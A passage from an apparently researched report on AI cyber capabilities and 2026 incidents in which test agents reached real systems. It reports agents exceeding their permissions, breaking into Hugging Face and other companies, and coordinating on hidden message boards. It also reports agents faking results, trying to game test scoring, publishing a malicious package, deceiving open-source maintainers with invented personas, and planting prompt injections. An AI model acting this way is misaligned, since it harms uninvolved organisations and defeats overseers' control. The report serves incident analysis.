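| Android | Copies photos and other data from a locked phone | The attacker has the phone and connects to it by USB | Anthropic says Google has fixed it |
| Windows | Crashes a server and keeps it down | The server accepts HTTP/3, a newer way of delivering web pages | April |
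| Linux | Takes full control of a server without a login or any action by a user | The server accepts multipath TCP, which spreads one connection over several routes | October 15 |

Some of the five attacks are more alarming than others. The Android attack requires stealing the phone, and the Windows attack only crashes the server. The Linux attack has the worst effect, but it works only on servers that use one particular feature. An attacker would probably want the Chrome attack most, because many people use Chrome and the victim only has to open a page.

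The main objection to the Firefox experiment doesn't apply to the Chrome attack, because the target was an ordinary copy of the browser with its defences in place. The model had to combine four flaws to get past them. In the demonstration, the Mac's Calculator app opened by itself within seconds of the page loading. Opening Calculator is the traditional harmless way to show that an attacker could have run anything. By October 20, Google had fixed 62 high-severity or critical Chrome flaws that Anthropic had reported, including 13 that allowed an escape from the sandbox.

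Anthropic built all five attacks in a laboratory and reported the flaws before publishing anything. It says the attacks needed little or no action from the victim. That is true of four of them, but the hard part of the Android attack is getting hold of the phone.

### A firmware flaw found twice

Firmware is the software that starts a machine before its operating system loads. Most server firmware is based on the open-source project EDK II. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (November 30, 2026) describes a flaw in EDK II that the company found with another research model and helped patch.

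The flaw is a memory error in the code that lets a machine start up over a network, as servers often do during installation. An attacker who can reach the machine at that moment can crash it. If the attacker also knows exactly which version of the firmware it runs, they may be able to run their own code before the operating system loads. That would get around Secure Boot, which is supposed to let only approved operating systems start. When ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) appeared on December 2, nobody had reported an attack using the flaw. The source code now has a fix, but each manufacturer still has to add it to its own firmware, which Anthropic expects to take months for some machines.

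Google's review system, which is based on its Gemini models, had already flagged the same flaw in May. Google's engineers used the flaw to start an unapproved operating system on a machine with Secure Boot switched on. Anthropic's model found it independently in early September, from the source code alone. ThreatRoundup reports that both companies traced the mistake to April 2008.

The flaw apparently went unreported for 18 years before two companies' models found it within about four months of each other. This is some of the best evidence that the ability isn't limited to Anthropic's models, and most of the other examples come from Anthropic's publications. It also suggests that an attacker with a similar model could have found the flaw that summer.

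### What outsiders can check

Most of these results come from companies that make the models and benefit from looking impressive. They also have a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws. When Carlini and colleagues published in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the researchers had found, so readers had to take most of the researchers' claims on trust.

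Anthropic tries to reduce the need for trust by publishing hashes in advance. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. Nobody can work out the document's contents from the hash or produce a different document with the same hash. If Anthropic publishes the hash of a report in April and the report itself in August, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had the report in April. Anthropic's public ledger had 7,349 such entries on November 2.

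A hash proves only that a file existed. Carlini and colleagues point out that the file could be empty, so until the report comes out, the hash is no evidence that the flaw is real.

Patches are better evidence, because a maintainer had to agree that something was wrong and anyone can read the changed code. The same public page lists dozens of flaws with their CVE numbers, so readers can compare the entries with the maintainers' own records. One critical flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library, would have let an attacker impersonate any website. Another, in the chat system Rocket.Chat, gave strangers an administrator's powers.

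Several large software makers have also confirmed that Anthropic found the flaws. Google's release notes credit an Anthropic researcher "assisted by Claude" for some of the Chrome fixes, and Apple credits both the company and its model. The public record for the Windows flaw lists no finder, and The Hacker News could not find any record of the Android fix.

None of this shows how much of the work the model did by itself. Anthropic says the October attacks needed initial prompting and little human involvement, but it hasn't explained what people did at each stage. If experts chose the targets and helped the model whenever it got stuck, an attacker would need similar experts. Independent tests such as AISI's are more informative here, because the testers know what help the model had.

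Outside reviewers have also checked Anthropic's severity ratings. According to The Decoder, 90.6% of the findings that outside firms had reviewed by May 22 were real, and 62.4% were both real and of high or critical severity. The second figure is lower than the 89% agreement on severity in April, though the two measure different things. Reviewers receive the most serious findings first, so the model had presumably rated most of these as high or critical. It therefore seems very good at telling whether a flaw is real, but often overrates the danger. The firms work for Anthropic under contract, though this result suggests that they don't simply approve whatever they receive.

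### Could a smaller or older model have done it?

The security startup AISLE accepts that the flaws are real but doubts that finding them takes an expensive new model. It says that even some small open models, which anyone can download and run, recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, restricting access to the largest models would slow attackers less than Anthropic hopes, and defenders wouldn't need to wait to be invited to use them.

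However, a researcher who shows a model the faulty piece of code has already done most of the search. The result also means little unless the same model can recognise sound code, because a model that flagged all code as faulty would catch every flaw and still be useless.

A better test is curl, a program that a huge number of devices use to transfer data. Its maintainers had searched it with several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at discovery. That is reasonable, but curl is one of the most carefully checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left for any model to find.

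Mythos Preview's advantage is much clearer in writing exploits. It exploited a FreeBSD flaw without help, while Opus 4.6 needed a person's guidance when an independent research company got it to exploit the same flaw. This and the results from ExploitBench and Firefox make it hard to argue that the improvement in exploit-writing is mostly publicity.

In June, Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding vulnerabilities may lie mainly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. In Anthropic's later logic-error test, newer models did far better than older ones using the same method, which suggests a larger difference, although memorised answers probably explain part of the gap. A fairer comparison would give old and new models the same budget and have them search software that nobody has searched with AI before.

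## How did OpenAI's models come to break into Hugging Face?

OpenAI's models were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well an agent can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. University researchers designed it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave them comments and access to models. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks built from flaws in real software, including 193 from the Linux kernel and 185 from V8. The agent receives a vulnerable program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. A separate virtual computer runs the same program and holds a flag, as in a capture-the-flag exercise. The agent can reach the flag only by running code it has no right to run.

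The published test has a second check, in which another AI model reads the record of the attempt and rejects the attempt if the agent used anything other than the intended flaw. OpenAI's version did not include this check. But its instructions told the agents that other routes would count as failure, and some agents later read about the second check online and assumed it applied to them.

ExploitGym is hard. When Wang and colleagues gave models two hours per task, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157. Some tasks are impossible because not every flaw can be exploited, though the designers did not intend this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. Two of these investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief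 scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the incident.

### The models and their sandbox

OpenAI ran the test on several models, and two of them took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells. The other was a research model of about the same size that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model.

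OpenAI switched off its cyber safeguards, as is usual in such tests. It also left out other protections that its public products have, such as an automatic reviewer that checks an agent's actions.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other, and their sandboxes had no direct internet connection. Agents often need to install software packages, though, so OpenAI let them fetch these through Artifactory, a JFrog service that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Artifactory was the only service the agents had permission to use, and it could reach the internet to download packages. Agents in separate sandboxes all used it, many with the same login, so it connected them to each other as well as to the internet.

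### Notes between agents in May

The events that led to the attack began about two months earlier, while OpenAI was training new models. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, describes an agent that received a spreadsheet task on May 8. The task depended on online files that the agent had no way to open, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried to break into Artifactory to get the files and failed, but in the process it found that it could save a file there.

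On May 12, another agent needed a protein database that was missing from its task. It saved a note in Artifactory asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. From May 13, other agents came across such notes and began leaving their own, creating what OpenAI calls a message board. Their ordinary login let them save files, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw to do this.

By May 26, agents had found a flaw that let them send internet requests through Artifactory, and had shared what they knew about it on the message board. On the same day, other agents with limited web access found six login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. They used these to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small program there that relayed their web requests. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July break-in, but agents were already using strangers' Hugging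 Face accounts six weeks before it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed part of this in late May, when it saw some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The information did not reach the people who later dealt with the consequences.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. According to this summary, OpenAI began training the persistent research model on June 11. That model had access to Artifactory and to the messages that earlier models had left there.

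### An alert, an outage and a partial repair

On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym found a flaw in how Artifactory renewed logins and used it to make themselves administrators. Within three days they were running their own commands on the service.

OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on June 27 because something was scanning the research network for machines that would accept a connection. The staff who responded traced the scanning to ExploitGym. They also found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the test, so it continued.

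A week later, on July 4, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. This led to a second investigation, which found an administrator account that no employee had created. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, cancelled the agents' logins, blocked the route they had used to become administrators, and built a fresh copy. It reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6 and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

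Rebuilding Artifactory erased the message board by accident. OpenAI says the leaders of the response did not know the board existed or understand why it mattered. The people who responded on June 27 had seen it, so poor communication within the company was at least part of the failure.

The decision to resume testing on July 7 probably mattered more to the break-in than the June 27 decision. Stopping the run on June 27 would have ended the activity then under way, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that began in July. By July 7, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a service on its network, and it repaired the particular flaw they had used. It did not yet understand that agents had been working together and reaching the internet for weeks. The research model had also been able to do both during part of its training, and erasing the messages could not undo that.

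### Back on the internet by July 8

The new runs launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to work for days. The earliest run that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. Roughly three hours later, an agent reached a public website through the rebuilt Artifactory.

On July 8, agents also found new ways to leave each other messages. At about 23:00, an agent that had spent hours on an impossible task posted a request for ideas, which started what became the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how the test generated its flags, so any of them could have submitted the right answer and received full marks. But they expected the second check, so they kept looking for a way to make a false solution look genuine.

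Hundreds of agents divided this work among themselves. One of them, which had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, took over the founder's notes and sent out hundreds of assignments. To get results that might help the others, some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own attempts.

On July 9, the agents gained access to two systems outside OpenAI. They took control of an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was using to run CyberGym. This let them run commands with full access to the internet. They also found a leaked password for someone's account on a file-storage service that OpenAI does not name, which gave them somewhere to keep their tools and stolen data.

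The board's founder had also found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that it thought might be useful, and had asked whether anyone could find a way to log in. On the morning of July 10, an agent responding to this request found login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the message board. OpenAI counted 14 tokens, all with permission to add files to Hugging Face. Other agents spent the rest of the day trying to open accounts and asking the owners of restricted datasets for access, and a few owners agreed.

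### The intrusion of July 11 to 13

Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets so that visitors can preview them. Early on Saturday, July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in this processing and made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal private files, including passwords for the company's own systems. Another agent repeated the attack and posted instructions, and hundreds of other agents stopped other work to join in.

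At about 16:00 that day, an agent used a second flaw to run its own commands on one of the servers. Other agents then spread from machine to machine. Over the next 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access to several of Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of computers that work as one.

Much of the attack then stopped, and nobody has explained why. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down, because the agents had not mentioned running out of budget. OpenAI did not yet know about the intrusion, so the shutdown was presumably not an attempt to stop it.

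The remaining agents carried on for another day and a half. They downloaded a private 731-megabyte file belonging to CyberGym, and on July 13 they copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. They also proposed a change to the company's source code, but nobody accepted it. Later that day Hugging Face locked them out. Some agents noticed that their passwords had stopped working and used the board to tell the others.

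### The scale of the attack

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and July 13 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. On July 11, when the attack peaked, over 90% of the agents active on the board took part.

These counts look fairly reliable. The investigators had a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts recording what each agent did and wrote. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had sent them, and concluded that the transcripts covered the senders of well over 95% of the board's activity. The true number of messages is somewhat higher because agents sometimes communicated elsewhere.

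Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions in the attack between July 9 and July 13, according to the summary of its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That total covers only the actions that the company could recover from logs, many of which came from the computer that the agents had taken over at Modal.

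### What the agents reached

The agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They collected passwords and keys for its databases, cloud accounts, internal network, code repositories and staff messaging system. The only customer content they opened was five datasets whose names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym. They also read some technical records of customers' searches. They copied some private test material into public datasets, in at least one case after encrypting it.

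Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any public model, dataset or software package. The agents had collected far more access than they used, so the loss of customers' data was probably limited more by what they were looking for than by Hugging Face's defences. Someone with the same access who wanted to steal private models or plant malicious code would have been in a good position to try.

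OpenAI has identified four accounts on four other services that the agents entered using passwords exposed online. The agents used one to relay their traffic and another, on the unnamed storage service, to hold data. They looked at the other two without changing anything. Modal says its own platform remained secure and the agents controlled only its customer's part of the platform. OpenAI also found a few accounts that its models had entered during other tests.

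The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. On July 9, they replaced a stored copy of some test software with their own version so that the test would load it and make their task easy. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the replacement. On July 19, agents became administrators of a cluster that OpenAI used for research and read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were not affected.

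### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself. It uses language models to sort through security alerts, and several alerts taken together revealed the intrusion. The company closed the two flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, began replacing its passwords and told the police. On July 16 it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which describes an attack that AI agents carried out from beginning to end. The company did not know whose model the agents used. Commercial models had refused to help analyse the attack, so it had used an open one.

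The next day, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attackers had taken any of OpenAI's data. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the event as one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent, but still could not identify where the agent came from.

The decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Staff started shutting down the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, the agents read the 956 secrets and took over the research cluster. Three minutes before the shutdown began, one of them captured a flag by writing an exploit, as the test required.

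At first nobody at OpenAI connected any of this with Hugging Face. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face passwords in the agents' storage account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already changed two of them because of a break-in to its own systems. It had also found the same storage account and the internet address of OpenAI's Artifactory. The two companies realised they were investigating the same attack, and OpenAI announced this the following day.

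OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible a week after the break-in ended, and only because they had gone on to attack OpenAI. The company has software that reads models' written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI later tried the software's current version on records of the tests and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. By then OpenAI had improved the software using what it learned from the incident, so this result may overstate how well the monitoring would have worked in July.

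### Corrections to the first accounts

In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the more capable of the two models a "pre-release model", which suggested that customers might soon be using it. A week later, it said the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release.

OpenAI also said in the announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the alert on July 19, but OpenAI did not mention that staff had seen earlier signs. The Black Hat talk on August 5 added the notes from May and the July outage. Willison's detailed timeline of the talk does not include the sighting in late May or the alert on June 27. OpenAI described both in what it published on August 26 and conceded that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

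The number of reported flaws also grew. The first announcement mentioned one zero-day in the package service. By July 28, as Willison noted, JFrog had published a new version of Artifactory and credited OpenAI in the release notes with finding eight vulnerabilities.

Both companies at first believed that the agents had broken in to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. This explanation is more convincing because many of the agents already had the flags and were confident that their tasks had no proper solution.

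The two companies' accounts still differ on some details. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face dates the agents' first command with full control of an outside computer to 04:01 UTC on July 9. OpenAI's table of events gives 11:34 for the first confirmed full control on the Modal application. The difference hardly affects the story, but it suggests that neither company has a complete record.

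### What remains undisclosed

Wijk and colleagues received about $400,000 worth of free model use from OpenAI but no other payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. OpenAI withheld the size of the agents' budgets and some facts about how it had trained and used the research model. It also limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it.

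Many transcripts were also far too long for a person to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise them, although it was one of the two models under investigation. They found that it made mistakes and tended to accept the agents' own view of events, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained results the agents had faked. All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious experiments, but better fakes would have been harder to find. The investigators' descriptions of what particular agents did and why are therefore less certain than their counts.

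They could not question the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI limited their investigation to June 26 through July 13, and nearly everything they examined dates from July 7 or later. They did not check OpenAI's technical report or assess how the company had responded. OpenAI's account is the only public source on the May notes, the handling of the June 27 alert, and the July 19 takeover of OpenAI's own cluster.

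## In which other tests did models reach real systems?

OpenAI's announcement that its models had broken into Hugging Face led Anthropic to check its own tests. On July 23, 2026, two days after the announcement, Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model might have been able to reach the internet. It found signs of internet access that day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By July 24 it had identified three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations on July 27 and published an account of the incidents on July 30. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

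The search missed a fourth incident because the AI agents Anthropic used to find tests with internet access overlooked a batch. Anthropic came across the batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and found a break-in from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records of model training and many tests unrelated to security. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. A Claude model reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

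The wider search is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models had not carried out other break-ins on this scale, because it found all four known cases again. It is weaker evidence about less serious misconduct, and Anthropic disclosed several minor cases in October. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from other periods.

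### One outside partner and an open connection

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises from Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for AI developers. Each exercise had a fictional scenario, and the instructions said that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the exercises did have internet access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Neither company noticed until the July search.

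The instructions also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise, so a model that got stuck was free to look elsewhere, and it had some reason to treat whatever it found as simulated. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating the scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. This would have been easy to do, and people who test a real company's security normally agree on a list of permitted targets before they start.

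The models ran without cyber safeguards but had their ordinary safety training. In each run, one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. OpenAI's agents had needed a zero-day to get out of their sandboxes, but the Claude models could use the open connection. In the three incidents Anthropic described in July, the Claude models then got into real systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

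### A real company with a fictional company's name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. It took about 1,800 actions against the right target without success. It then searched for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found a real company with almost the same name, whose application was on the public internet.

The model broke in and downloaded the email addresses of all the application's users. It also read private data, copied chat histories and deleted a user's account. The attack ended when the application stopped responding.

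Three other runs of the same exercise led to attacks on the same company. In all four runs, the model wrote at some point that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic judged this the most harmful of the three incidents it described in July. Anthropic dated the earliest attacks to April. Those were probably the attacks on this company, because Opus 4.7 was the oldest of the three models.

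The model also found user accounts that seemed to be left over from other capture-the-flag attempts. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents created them. They may have come from the other three runs, or from another developer's model doing the same exercise.

### A harmful package on a public registry

The incident that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model read in one of the exercise's files that someone at the fictional company would regularly install a certain Python package. No such package existed, so the model set out to publish a harmful one under that name and wait for its target to install it. Anthropic thinks this may have been the intended solution, but the model used the real PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes.

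The model spent most of the run opening an account on PyPI. At one point it looked for money to buy a phone number, which it thought it needed to register. A human contestant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable, but it then decided that the internet it could see was simulated.

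PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to see whether they are harmful. One company's scanner exposed its login details, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. The damage probably didn't spread further because ordinary programmers had no reason to install a package they had never heard of. The run reached its time limit while the model was preparing a second harmful package.

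### About 9,000 targets scanned

The third incident involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working on the exercise. The model searched for the missing machine and reached the public internet. It tested whether this internet was real and concluded that the network was a sealed copy.

The model scanned roughly 9,000 targets. It assumed that the machines near its old target belonged to other contestants' exercises, and tried to break into several. It got into one company's application, where it downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the machine remotely. Later it recognised the name of a real company, decided that the company was not part of the exercise, and stopped. A remark in its reasoning suggests that this happened in June.

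This was the only one of the four incidents in which the model stopped because it recognised that its target was real. In July, Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging because the research model was the newest of the three. By September, Anthropic was more cautious because experiments suggested that the same model would usually have carried on.

### The model that tried to give up

The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which cut the target off and made the exercise impossible. The model recognised the problem and tried to end the task, but a mistake in Anthropic's test software prevented the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times.

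It also kept looking for the flag. It reached the internet by the same route that the research model later used, and found a machine belonging to an outside party. A password in a file there gave it administrator access. It collected more passwords, changed settings to make the machine easier to access, and read one person's private information. The run ended when it used up its token budget.

Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model kept trying to stop. That seems a fair judgement of the model, but the test was flawed, and the break-in would probably not have happened if the command for giving up had worked. The incident also went unnoticed for about seven months, longer than any of the others.

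### OpenAI, Meta and Google had similar incidents

Irregular also tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Google, and all three companies have confirmed similar break-ins. Willison (2026) keeps a running list of them in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*.

OpenAI's case closely resembles the one involving Opus 4.7. The fictional target shared its name with a real internet address, the exercise was mistakenly connected to the internet, and the model exploited the real website. Neither developer has named the company its model attacked, so it may have been the same one.

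OpenAI blames an error in the test's set-up. However, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the internet access was meant to make the tests realistic (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). According to this person, the companies had different expectations of how the tests would run because they had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. This account is closer to Anthropic's description of a misunderstanding than to a purely technical mistake.

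Meta's case became public in early August. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed that a model had exploited a vulnerability at another company, and attributed the model's internet access to a configuration error by Irregular. Irregular told Meta about the break-in, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. Irregular said that the model had not escaped from a sandbox or done anything sophisticated. Meta has not named the victim or disclosed whether the model saw any private data.

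Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. In one case it guessed passwords until one worked, and in the other two it found login details left in a public code repository. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the company as real. Willison notes that Google knew about the break-ins in July but confirmed them only on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal asked. Google said it did not need to announce them because the model had done no harm.

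In total, models from four developers got into the systems of up to nine organisations during Irregular's tests. Since so many different models did this in one company's tests, the tests themselves are probably a large part of the cause. But the models also behaved differently from one another once they were on the internet. If Google's account is right, Gemini stopped all three times in the situation where Opus 4.7 carried on all four times.

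In an earlier test that became public in April, Anthropic told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape its sandbox, and it succeeded. It then went beyond its instructions by posting details of the escape on several obscure public websites, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing*.

### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, partly so they could download tools. It was comparing two simulated networks and ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. On the morning of July 28, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines involved.

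AISI then identified 19 actions that agents had taken outside the exercise since July 25, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The difference between the models looks real, but errors in the instructions may not have affected both models equally. These errors made some runs appear impossible to complete by permitted means.

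A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions as part of one long effort. The agent found a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where developers share code, and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. It also messaged real people directly and planted text meant to trick their AI coding tools into running harmful instructions.

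A member of the public then warned that the proposed change contained malware. The agent denied this and used a second account to post what looked like an independent review in its favour. The maintainer refused the change.

The agent came closest to succeeding when someone who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment to see what it did. The agent could briefly access that environment. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

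One of the agents also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. OpenAI's agents had cooperated through a service inside the company, whereas AISI's used a public website. Keeping agents on separate machines evidently does little to stop them from cooperating if they can all write to the same place on the internet.

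AISI stresses that no agent escaped from a sandbox or attacked the institute's own systems. That is true, but agents did try to deceive people. Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access, but not at all surprised by how they used it. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, less capable models, and accepts that it should have reconsidered the risk sooner.

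### OpenAI's agents on public wikis

Some of OpenAI's agents misused other people's websites without any instruction to attack a target. In September, four outside researchers reported that agents taking a web research test had exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks on public wikis, which anyone can edit. The agents had permission to use the web, but OpenAI had not meant them to communicate with each other this way.

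The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then checked its own sites. It found that OpenAI's agents had edited some pages, tried and failed to exploit a public note-taking tool, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to a database. The edits seem to have begun on May 12, a day after the first edits on another wiki. Willison thinks most of this activity probably came from the same group of agents or a similar one.

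Three of the four researchers also reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby software, in May, and that OpenAI had not disclosed the attack. Agents looking for information also broke into several websites, including some Australian government sites, according to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026).

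These cases show that outsiders can sometimes find what a developer has missed or not disclosed. They could here because the agents had left their messages on public pages. Outsiders investigating a break-in at a private company would have much less evidence.

### Unintended actions on live websites

On October 9, Anthropic reported that its review of its models' activity, which began in July, had also found them misusing real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The agents had mostly been looking for information online. According to Сизов, some of them exploited software flaws, used databases without paying the fees, and found ways around limits on the information they could pass on.

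One model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before the last step. Anthropic did not name the site, but two people with knowledge of the matter told The New York Times that it belonged to the State Department. They said the agents had submitted 20 visa applications, all incomplete, and that the department had not processed any of them.

The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. On July 18, it was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that asks the public for information about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's form as if it might know something about one of the cases.

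The site marked the tip as spam and never passed it on to the police. They learned of it 81 days later, when Anthropic told them on October 7. The tip wasted nobody's time, but a more convincing one could have sent detectives after a false lead or raised a family's hopes. Sending the tip took no hacking skill, so making models worse at hacking would not have prevented it.

Fortune reports that Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Anthropic considers them much less serious than the earlier break-ins, which seems right in terms of damage. But in September, it had thought that the behaviour behind those break-ins was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, when nobody is telling Claude to carry out an attack. The October cases are some evidence against that, because these models ignored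 limits while doing everyday work.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents, as Europa Press reported in *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

### How the main cases compare

Hugging Face is the only organisation in this table that is known to have discovered a break-in by itself. All dates are in 2026.

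| Model and tester | When | Isolation | Harm | Who detected it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic | January | Missing | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's data | Anthropic | About seven months |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic | Probably April | Missing | Copied a company's user data and deleted an account | Anthropic | About three months |
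| Gemini, Google | May | Missing | Entered three companies' systems | Not published | Google knew by July |
| OpenAI agents on wikis | From May | Web access allowed | Filled public wikis with messages | Outside researchers | Up to four months |
| Research model, Anthropic | Probably June | Missing | Entered one company's application | Anthropic | About a month |
| Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic | By July | Missing | Ran harmful code on 15 systems and entered one company's database | PyPI removed the package; Anthropic found the break-in | Under an hour for the package; not published for the break-in |
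| Muse Spark 1.1, Meta | By August | Missing | Changed a company's internal systems | Irregular told Meta | Not published |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's test | By August | Missing | Exploited a real website | Not published | Not published |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model, OpenAI | July 9–13 | Broken | Entered Hugging Face and accounts on other services | Hugging Face | About two days; OpenAI took nine to connect it with its own agents |
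| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic | July 18 | Web access allowed | Sent police a false tip | Anthropic | Police learned after 81 days |
| Mostly Claude Mythos 5, AISI | July 25–28 | Web access allowed | Tried to deceive maintainers into accepting malicious code | AISI | Three days |

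## Why did models go beyond their tests?

There have been two competing explanations since July. One is that people built the tests badly, leaving connections open and setting unclear or impossible tasks. The other is that the models showed poor judgment by carrying on after they saw signs that they were attacking real organisations. Both can be true of the same incident. To separate them, it helps to ask whether the same model would have stopped in a better test, and whether a different model would have stopped in the same test. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published experiments that bear on both questions.

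### The case against the tests

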